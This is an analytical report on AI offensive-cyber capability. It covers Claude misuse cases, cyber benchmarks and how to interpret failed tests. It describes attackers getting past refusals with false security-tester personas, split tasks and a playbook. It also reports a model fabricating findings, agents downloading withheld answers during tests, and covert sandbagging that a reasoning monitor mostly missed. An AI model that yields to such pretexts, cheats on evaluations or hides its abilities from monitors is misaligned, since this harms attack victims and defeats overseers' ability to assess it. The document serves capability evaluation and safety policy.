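In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

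People began each attack by naming a target. They got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. After that, they mainly decided whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into the network, and which data to take.

Claude did most of the work between the operator's decisions. In one sequence, it scanned a target, found a flaw that let outsiders send requests through the target's server, wrote an exploit and tested it. After an operator reviewed the findings and approved the attack, Claude broke in and began exploring the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes. In another sequence, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator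 spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the result.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which covers the hands-on steps rather than the choice of aims. It based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, Claude made several requests per second.

That pace is strong evidence that nobody was directing each command, but weaker evidence about who supplied the judgement, because ordinary scanning software works just as fast. The percentage also depends on what one counts. The operators accounted for between 1% and 14% of the working time in the two timed sequences, but people made all the decisions to attack, go deeper and take data.

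The attackers also had to check Claude's results because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts doubted parts of the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let others look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get the model to cooperate so much more than it did with other users. Critics also pointed out that few of the attacks had succeeded and that the tools were ordinary. Anthropic had reported both facts, and said the group had focused its development work on connecting existing tools to Claude.

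Guru and colleagues later argued that this orchestration was what made the group dangerous. The group used 30 attack techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk actors, yet received the maximum risk score of 100. The score adds little to the argument, because one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm. Comparing techniques is more persuasive, because a list of them would not have set the group apart from much less serious attackers.

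### The Mexican government breach

A series of intrusions into Mexican public bodies is the best-documented misuse case to come to light in 2026, because investigators found the attacker's conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli company. The attacks began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. Gambit found that the hacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

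The hacker first claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Claude objected when told to delete logs, since a legitimate researcher would need to document the work. The hacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests.

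Gambit says that when Claude ran into problems, the hacker asked ChatGPT for advice on lateral movement, which credentials opened which systems, and the likelihood of being caught. OpenAI says its models refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules.

Claude and the hacker both directed the operation. Claude produced thousands of reports recommending the next targets and the credentials to use, and the hacker asked it where else to find government identities. A person who mostly follows a model's advice contributes less than one who draws up the plan, but this hacker also supplied the playbook and looked for help when Claude got stuck. The operation was therefore assisted, although Claude did much of the planning.

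Some of the alleged victims dispute Gambit's account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

| Question | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Mexican breach, 2025–26 | exploit_agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and rescue | People chose targets, approved the main steps and checked results | A hacker supplied the playbook and sought help elsewhere; Claude suggested targets | No person during exploitation, according to Google |
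| Novelty | Known class of flaw in the detailed example; mostly standard tools | At least 20 flaws, with no sign that any was new | Flaws that vendors had already fixed |
| Defences | Important targets; strength of defences unclear | Government networks; strength of defences unclear | Web applications still missing a fix |
| Completeness | Completed operations, including data theft | Completed operations, including data theft | Working exploits; stolen data on the same server |
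| Reliability, scale and cost | A handful of successes in about 30 targets | Eight public bodies, two of which dispute it | Runs continuously; mainly French websites |

None of these cases is good evidence that a model meets the Critical threshold. People intervened in the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach, and exploit_agent relied on known flaws.

### Whether autonomy is the right line

The main argument for drawing the line at autonomy is that skilled attackers are scarce. A model that assists experts makes them faster, but the number of experts still limits the number of serious attacks. A model that needs no expert removes that limit. In July 2026, researchers described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in which an agent carried out the attack. One of them told CyberScoop that the skill needed for a full ransomware operation had dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent".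 This is a slight overstatement, since the agent used a password that a person had apparently obtained in an earlier break-in.

An autonomous model may also attack without anyone asking it to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An assistant that can't get far without an expert poses much less of this risk, however useful it is to criminals. The risk of unrequested attacks is the best reason for the Critical tier to require safeguards during development.

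Autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm an attack will do. The Mexican hacker, working closely with Claude, reportedly took data from some of the country's most important institutions, while the DeepSeek agent worked alone and compromised nobody. Autonomous attacks can also be easier to catch. Google found that agents running without restrictions leave noisy traces. An attack can also be fast without being fully autonomous, since a person made the important decisions in the ten-hour ransomware attack.

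The difference matters most for the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers. The attackers most likely to cause it are probably states and large criminal groups, which already employ skilled people and could spare someone to guide a model. A model that needed this guidance but made the team ten times more effective would fall outside the Critical threshold, even though it could be more dangerous than a mediocre agent that needed no help.

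A model can also stop needing human help without any change to the model itself. Guru and colleagues expect the differences between attackers to come increasingly from their scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and links the stages of an attack. If a model fails alone only because it loses track of earlier results, someone may fix that with better scaffolding a month after release. A classification that depends on the model needing a person should therefore explain what the person supplied and why software couldn't supply it.

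A model that can autonomously defeat strong defences should still qualify for the higher tier because of the danger it poses during development, but autonomy shouldn't be required. The cyber threshold needs an equivalent of OpenAI's biology condition on help for experts, so that a model would be Critical if it let a skilled team cause severe harm that the team could not cause without it. Testing this would mean giving expert teams the same hardened targets with and without the model. That is slower and more expensive than running the model alone, but a test without experts can't measure how much the model helps them.

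## Which tests can tell the tiers apart

Nearly all published cyber tests run the model without a team of experts. They differ mainly in how much work the evaluators do beforehand. Evaluators may confirm that a program contains a flaw, point to the flaw, write an input that triggers it, or switch off the defences. A model has to manage without this help to meet OpenAI's Critical exploit condition, so success on a test that provides more of it is weaker evidence that the model has reached the Critical tier.

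### Puzzles with planted flaws

Capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs) give the solver the most help. Each puzzle is a small program that somebody has deliberately made vulnerable, so the solver knows a solution exists. Success means retrieving the hidden text, or flag. Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from four competitions, ranges in difficulty from puzzles that the first human team solved in two minutes to others that took 25 hours, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*.

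In July 2026, OpenAI used 63 public puzzles as a test for the High tier. They cover websites, running programs, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model gets a Linux computer with common security tools. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) graded suite has 96 short tasks, and the easiest would suit someone like a data analyst, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Irregular's Atomic Challenges also have a single objective each, and its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives results for 22 medium and hard ones.

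Short tasks work well for identifying a missing skill. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged over 90% on Irregular's tasks in network attacks and in vulnerability research, but only 56% on avoiding detection. High scores are also some evidence that a model meets the High exploit condition. They can't show that it meets either Critical condition, because the flaws are planted and nobody is defending the program. The model also never has to decide whether a program is worth attacking or when to abandon a lead, which people who look for flaws in real products do all the time.

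### Exploiting known flaws

CVE-Bench uses real flaws in web applications such as online shops and content-management systems. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. The model received only a general description of what to do, without the source code, and had to find and exploit the flaw by probing the application from outside.

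CVE-Bench calls this the "zero-day" configuration, which is misleading because the flaws are all public and the model may have read about them in training. OpenAI's security experts also consider them relatively straightforward. OpenAI used the test to measure consistency, averaging single attempts over three runs. A high score supports the High exploit condition, since these are flaws in the kind of software criminals attack, but it is not evidence about hardened targets.

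*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses much harder targets. It contains 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages) and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI ran 869 of them. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. It must then write an exploit that runs unauthorized code, and retrieve a flag to prove it worked. A second AI model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

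Wang and colleagues ran the main ExploitGym test with standard defences switched off and a limit of two hours per task. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers reran the solved tasks with defences on, the totals fell to 45 and 21. Anyone using an ExploitGym score to choose a tier therefore needs to know which setting produced it. OpenAI doesn't specify the setting when describing its own runs.

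Counting only the intended flaw excludes some of the most relevant evidence. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, but Wang and colleagues didn't count 90 of them because the model had used a different flaw. Often it had found a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Occasionally it abandoned the assigned flaw as unusable and searched the program for another. Excluding these runs makes sense when comparing models on the same task, but they deserve a closer look when assigning a tier, because the Critical condition requires a model to find its own flaw rather than exploit a supplied one. Each alternative flaw would need checking, since the model may have recalled some of them from older software.

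ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, but *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades 16 separate abilities, arranged in five levels. From lowest to highest, the levels are reaching the faulty code with an input, triggering the flaw, building exploit primitives inside V8's sandbox, building primitives that work outside it, and running code of the model's choosing. The test uses 41 known V8 flaws and keeps the normal defences on. The model receives the source code and the fix, which shows where the flaw was, and has 300 turns.

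ExploitBench is useful because it shows where a model gets stuck. In May 2026, all nine models that Lee and Brumley tested could reach nearly all the faulty code. GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox for 13 flaws but got outside it for only two. In the standard setup, it never ran its own code, while Mythos Preview did so for 18 of the 41 flaws.

Even a perfect score would leave much of the Critical exploit condition untested. The flaws are known, they are all in one product, and V8 is only part of a browser. Lee and Brumley also didn't grade whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version, or whether an attacker could use it in a real operation. The result is strong evidence of skill at making exploits, which is one requirement of the Critical tier.

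### Finding flaws in large programs

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the other half of the work. It gives the model the source code of the Linux kernel or of a JavaScript engine, either Chrome's V8 or Firefox's SpiderMonkey, but withholds the fix, the original report and the triggering input. The model has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the intended flaw. The current version covers 344 flaws. OpenAI used the May version, which covered 183 and didn't include Linux.

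GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the 344 tasks in SEC-bench Pro. For each task, the model is given the source files to examine, the kind of flaw to look for and the kind of error to expect, so the score doesn't show that it can find serious flaws at will. The model only has to trigger the right kind of crash, not exploit it. SEC-bench Pro can therefore support the discovery part of the High exploit condition, but the rest requires a test such as ExploitGym.

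The runs also turned up two previously unreported flaws in V8. Google paid a $20,000 bounty for one of them after Lee and colleagues used it to run their own code. So a test built from known flaws can produce evidence about zero-days if the evaluators investigate crashes that don't match the expected answer.

### Attacking current products

Irregular designed *FrontierCyber* to test zero-day discovery and exploitation directly. Its targets are systems such as phones, databases, hosted services and networks, all with their normal defences. Nobody has planted a flaw or told the model where to look. The model receives an objective that the evaluators can check, such as running code outside a sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges Irregular ran on it.

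This is much closer to the wording of the Critical exploit condition than any test with known flaws. But a solved challenge isn't necessarily a zero-day exploit. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found a fix in the public code of the program it was attacking. The developers had added it 55 minutes before the test began. The model worked out what the fix was for and had a working exploit chain about five hours after the fix appeared. The developers didn't release the fixed version for another four days, but they already knew about the flaw, so it wasn't a zero-day in the strict sense.

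An assessor would also have to count both challenges and products, and consider how severe each flaw was. Ten minor flaws in ten products would be weaker evidence than a few flaws that gave full control of well-defended products.

OpenAI introduced a smaller internal test of this kind, Sandbox Bench, with GPT-6 Astra. Its 22 challenges use software similar to parts of the company's own systems, and the model gets the source code. The format is a CTF, but every flaw except one was a zero-day, so a score on this test is far more relevant to Critical than the same score on ordinary puzzles. OpenAI surrounds the software with containers and virtual machines, so a model that breaks through it has defeated only the first layer of defence.

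### Scenarios and cyber ranges

None of the tests so far can show that a model meets either operation condition, because they end once it has found or exploited a flaw. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has 11 scenarios in which a model must carry an attack through several stages to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of them at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average. For the High operation condition, the seven solved scenarios suggest that the model has most of the necessary skills, but the 28% average suggests that an attacker couldn't rely on it. Irregular's summary of the results doesn't describe the defences in each scenario, so it is hard to say whether the targets were "reasonably hardened".

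The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. Another AISI range, Doing Life, has only 23 steps but somewhat better security, including antivirus software on every machine, and AISI considers the two about equally difficult overall.

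| Model | The Last Ones, completed | Doing Life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | No published result |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | No published result |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in another round | Reached step 21 in 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Reached step 21 in 3 of 10; never completed |

The first results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and the second results come from AISI. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six successes and seven could easily be chance. The two versions of Mythos Preview raise a separate concern, because a developer may test an early version of a model and then release a more capable one.

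Based on these results, AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access and someone directed it to. The conclusion is cautious because The Last Ones has no staff watching the network, no defensive tools that respond to attacks and no penalty for setting off alerts. Completing the range is good evidence that a model can link many steps, but only partial evidence for the High operation condition, which requires reasonably hardened targets.

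Besides lacking defences, the ranges are limited as tests of the Critical operation condition because their designers arranged the steps of each one in a sequence that leads to the goal. A model that completes a range has therefore probably followed a planned route rather than devised a novel strategy. AISI's later Zero Energy range largely avoids this problem because it has a hardened network and no deliberately planted way in, but it still has no active defenders.

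Failed attempts on a range can also be hard to interpret. AISI notes that you can't tell from how far a model got whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. Short tests of that skill can help distinguish the two.

### Expert-supervised campaigns

The tests closest to the Critical exploit condition are long research campaigns against widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI used one such test, VulnLMP, to assess GPT-5.6 Sol. The model received source code for browsers and other targets, plus software that could keep many lines of research going for days. It had to choose where to look and write its own tools. OpenAI was looking for a working exploit chain. Crashes counted only as leads, and stronger results needed evidence that a separate checking system could confirm. OpenAI hasn't published the number of targets.

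Supervision affects what a test result would show. OpenAI describes the campaigns as "supervised and redirected over time" but doesn't specify whether people or software redirected them. If an expert steered the model towards the right flaw, a working exploit would not meet the Critical condition. A failure despite expert steering would be stronger evidence of a limit than a failure without it.

Before classifying GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced VulnLMP with automated benchmarks and expert-led tests against hardened browsers and operating systems. Expert-led tests are expensive and hard for outsiders to repeat, and the experts' choice of targets can affect the result. But they are the only tests here in which someone can follow up on a promising result, for example by checking whether an exploit works on a second product.

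### Cyber time horizons

AISI also combines results from its short tasks into a single measure, the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, a reverse-engineering puzzle that would take a person 12 hours counts as a 12-hour task, even though GPT-5.5 solved it in about 10 minutes.

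In its latest estimate, from February 2026, AISI found that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which gives less than threefold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the faster trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a still faster trend.

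The tasks used for this measure are also becoming too easy. Both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even though AISI limited how much text they could process. Without the limit, they would succeed so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

No particular time horizon corresponds to High or Critical, and the tasks used to measure time horizons have the same limits as other short tasks. Time horizons are more useful for deciding when to test again. If the horizon doubles in under five months, a developer shouldn't rely on results from about six months ago to classify a new model.

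### When scores mislead

A test is saturated when most models get nearly everything right, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. This has happened quickly. OpenAI chose its 63 puzzles because February's GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved them, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring 96.7%. Scores on Irregular's hardest short tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. OpenAI retired its puzzles and CVE-Bench in September 2026, and ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement either, because Astra got full marks on it. A saturated test still establishes a minimum level of skill, but it can't show an assessor how far above that minimum a model is.

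Contamination is harder to notice. It occurs when a model has seen the answers, or something close to them, during training. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw catalogued in 2023, which it failed to exploit. Astra then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to run its own code. This shows skill at exploitation, but not with the flaw the task was supposed to test, and OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's score.

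To guard against copied answers, Lee and Brumley's grader changes the details of the computer's memory between runs, so an exploit with fixed memory addresses fails. This defeated 429 submissions, but it can't stop a model from using a general technique or an entire second flaw that it memorized. In response, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. It also adopted SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test with 262 program files made from 19 privately written programs. SRE-Bench avoids contamination well, but reverse engineering alone doesn't meet any of the threshold conditions.

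Models can also find the answers during the test. When Lee and colleagues let agents use the internet, some of them downloaded the exact fix or triggering input that the researchers had withheld. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of 137 Linux tasks in those runs, compared with 106 offline, but the researchers had also changed the grading. OpenAI reports that a configuration error gave its models internet access in CTF-style tests that Irregular had meant to isolate. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

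Grading errors can raise or lower a score. Lee and colleagues compared two simple grading rules with manual review. A rule that accepted any crash credited GPT-5.5 with 58 V8 flaws, when it had triggered 49. A stricter rule, which required the crash to disappear once the developers had fixed the flaw, rejected 204 of 464 genuine successes across all the models and affected the strongest models most. The researchers therefore used an AI model as the judge, which wrongly accepted four results and missed 13.

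OpenAI found a problem with that grader too. The public version couldn't reliably trace a crash to the right part of the source code, and these errors limited how high a model could score. OpenAI used this version for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. For Astra, it added another agent that checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the crash. Lee and colleagues measured their error rates on the newer set of 344 flaws, so their good results don't rule out the fault OpenAI found in the May version.

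Some errors come from the test conditions. Lee and colleagues originally let models trigger Linux flaws with full administrator rights, even for flaws that matter because ordinary users can reach them. When they repeated 73 of GPT-5.5's apparent successes with ordinary rights, 49 failed. OpenAI also changed its ExploitBench scoring in September to give full marks for any flaw that let the model run its own code, which raised scores slightly. Comparing Sol's published July score with Astra's September score would therefore slightly exaggerate the improvement.

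The table lists the parts of OpenAI's two thresholds alongside the tests most directly relevant to them. No single test covers every part of a Critical condition.

| Part of the threshold | Most useful tests | What an assessor still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| High: finding and exploiting useful flaws | CVE-Bench; SEC-bench Pro for finding; ExploitGym with defences on for exploiting | That the model can do both reliably on software in current use |
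| High: complete operations against reasonably hardened targets | CyScenarioBench, The Last Ones, Doing Life | That the model could succeed while defenders were reacting |
| Critical: working zero-day exploits of all severity levels | FrontierCyber, Sandbox Bench, expert-led campaigns | That the maintainers didn't know about the flaws, and that some were of the most severe kind |
| Critical: many hardened critical systems | FrontierCyber, expert-led campaigns | How many different products the model exploited, and with which defences on |
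| Critical: no human intervention | Any of the tests in the two rows above, with a full record of the run | Whether anyone chose between leads or restarted the work |
| Critical: complete attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Hardened ranges such as Zero Energy | That the model could gain its own first access and cope with active defenders |
| Critical: a novel strategy | None of these tests | Whether independent experts consider the plan new |

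## How to draw conclusions from a test the model failed

A model that breaks into a hardened browser has the ability to do so, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, stopped it too early or left its refusals in place. A failure is evidence that the model lacks the skill only to the extent that the evaluators have excluded these other explanations.

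OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on a model's abilities. It wrote in July 2026 that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out abilities that neither its own testers nor outside ones had seen, and it repeated the warning for Astra in September. The company tries several kinds of prompts and scaffolding, but it can't try every combination.

### Testing at full strength

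Counting refusals as failures is an easy way to underestimate a model. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI's threshold for that test was 80%, so whether Astra reached it depended on how the company treated refusals.

Adjusting a score for refusals works better for a quiz than for a cyberattack. If a model refuses at the third step of a 30-step attack, evaluators can't tell whether it would have completed the rest, so they need a version that rarely refuses. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that OpenAI reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards for testing.

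Scaffolding matters most in long attacks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after hours of work it loses track of what it did earlier unless the scaffolding keeps a record. Evaluators can add software that replaces the early part of the work with a summary. Without this software, a model may not benefit from a longer run, and its failure would be due to the missing record rather than a lack of hacking skill.

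Evaluators can also run many copies of a model at once. Running them separately gives the model more chances to succeed, and having them report to a lead agent lets them divide up a large program. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subordinate agents in its expert-supervised tests.

Many short runs are a poor substitute for one long run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a fixed budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the model builds on its own earlier work. The paper compared software and mathematics tasks, not hacking, but developing an exploit also takes many steps, so the finding probably carries over.

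Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task, can raise scores with no change in tools. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fine-tuning raised a small open model's success rate on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. The model, Qwen3-14B, went from 2.0% to 7.7% with one attempt per puzzle, and from 3.0% to 9.6% with two. A frontier model has probably had much of this training already and would gain less. Outsiders would have to steal a closed model's weights to fine-tune it freely. A rule-out should still allow for theft, because it is one of the dangers that OpenAI's Critical safeguards address.

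### How far scores rise with budget

Until late 2025, evaluators could limit a model's budget with little effect on the results, because a model that got stuck usually stayed stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI allowed models 50 million tokens (word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

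Each time AISI doubled the token limit, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could move it across a threshold. Later measurements also show large gains. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14.

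A fixed token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Exploiting a hardened browser can take skilled people weeks, so a budget of 50 million tokens, though ample for a puzzle, may be far too small for a test of the Critical exploit condition.

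A time limit can also make a capable model fail a test. Astra needed 29 hours to build its first working exploit chain against a browser, so evaluators who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

A larger budget doesn't always improve a model's results. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that using more computing power to run a model brought diminishing returns and eventually a plateau, for models from every period it covered. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much when it runs to make up the difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores unevenly on the Cybench puzzles and made no meaningful difference on a defensive exercise. In that exercise, the model had often already missed the crucial piece of information and spent the extra money on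 more searches.

Evaluators should test at several compute budgets and publish the score at each one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they haven't found the model's limit. If it levelled off well below the threshold, the failure is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, though they still have to check that a time limit or poor scaffolding didn't cause the plateau.

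### What nine failures establish

When a model fails nine tasks out of nine, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the results are independent, the chance of nine failures is (1 − *p*)⁹, which is about 5% when *p* is 28% and lower when *p* is higher. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 28%. This conclusion is weak because it doesn't rule out a model that would succeed on a quarter of such tasks.

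It takes many more failures to bring this upper bound down to a reassuring level:

| Independent failures, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, attempted under the same conditions. An evaluator could infer little about attacks on databases from nine failures against phones, or about a week-long campaign from nine failures with a two-hour limit. An evaluator who tries each task five times still has nine independent results, not 45, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail all five attempts at a task for the same reason.

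An assessor also has to estimate how well a model in the higher tier would have done. If a Critical model would solve 30% of the tasks, it would fail all nine only 4% of the time, so nine failures would be good evidence that a model isn't Critical. But nine failures would be very weak evidence if a Critical model would solve only 5% of the tasks, because it would then fail all nine 63% of the time.

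OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical tier, but Astra solved none of the seven challenges it attempted at the same level of difficulty, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI classified Astra correctly, a score of zero on those challenges can't show that a model is below Critical.

### Attackers who can retry

An attacker may need only one success. If an attack works 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 60 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 60 fail is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. The same calculation gives the evaluator's upper bound on the success rate. Nine failures rule out only success rates so high that at least one of the nine attempts would almost certainly have worked, so they are weak evidence that an attacker who makes 60 attempts would fail.

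Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, 60 attempts would cost $600. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of successful attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $10 per attempt costs $200 per success. Attacks on real products would cost more than these isolated tasks, but even a price in the thousands wouldn't deter a serious criminal.

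Retrying works best when failures have no consequences. Exploit developers can often get their own copy of the product, attack it as many times as they like without alerting the eventual victim, and see at once whether the exploit runs. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't meet the Critical exploit condition. OpenAI's wording requires the finished exploit to work, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts.

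Failures matter much more in a live operation. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker succeeds only about a third of the time. If half of the failures alert defenders, the figure falls below 10%. Unreliability can therefore be a sound reason to decide that a model doesn't meet an operation condition, provided that the evaluators measured it against defenders who could react.

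Retries also help less when the attempts aren't independent. A model with an average success rate of 5% might beat one target in 20 every time and never beat the other 19. An attacker targeting one of those 19 would gain nothing by trying again and would have to choose a different target.

McFadyen and colleagues measure these abilities separately, as reach (the number of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts) and reliability (how consistently it solves them). Newer models improved on both. Reach is more relevant to the Critical exploit condition, since an attacker can often compensate for poor reliability by retrying.

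### Safety margins

Even a thorough test measures a model only as it was at the time of testing. Afterwards, people build better scaffolding, token prices fall, and the developer may update the model. A rule-out therefore needs a safety margin large enough that likely improvements before the next test won't carry the model across the threshold.

The budget curve helps to show how much safety margin a failed test leaves. Suppose a developer expects a Critical model to solve 40% of a set of tasks. Its own model solves 20% with 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget adds five percentage points. If that continued, the model would reach 40% at 800 million tokens. An attacker could reach that score by spending 16 times as much, or less once tokens became cheaper, and better scaffolding might reduce the cost further. The same 20-point gap would be much safer if the model's score had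 stopped rising at 10 million tokens.

A model's score can also change between tests. Sol scored about 10% on FrontierCyber in the July results and 15% (34 of 226 challenges) in the September results. The set of challenges had changed, so the difference doesn't prove that Irregular got more out of the model the second time. But a rule-out that depended on a gap of a few points would have been unreliable.

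Updates to a model can make a larger difference. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed this cyber range before. A developer should allow for such improvements or test again before release.

The longer a developer plans to wait before the next test, the wider the margin has to be. Testing with a small token budget can make a long wait look safer than it is, because it understates how much models improve from one to the next. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the time-horizon trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

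A new model needs its own assessment, even if the previous one fell well short of the threshold. Less than a month after ruling out Critical capability in Sol, OpenAI could not rule it out in Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) later compared Sol with both Astra models on the hardened Zero Energy range, where Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in about five hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

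Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have only five days. Attackers may have months to find better tools and prompts, so ruling out a capability based on a short test requires a wider safety margin.

### Models that underperform on purpose

All these calculations assume that the model tried to succeed. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes two reasons to doubt this: a model may be able to detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and it may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). If a model sandbagged on every task, evaluators would learn no more about its limits from 59 failures than from one. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that evaluation awareness will become harder to detect, because more capable models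 will probably be better at concealing it.

System cards published in 2026 give mixed evidence on sandbagging. Apollo found that Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have detected tests less often, or it may have detected them without mentioning them. Sol's accuracy also didn't fall when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer questions incorrectly. This is more direct evidence against sandbagging, though only in the situation Apollo tested.

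OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected this in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not be able to reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

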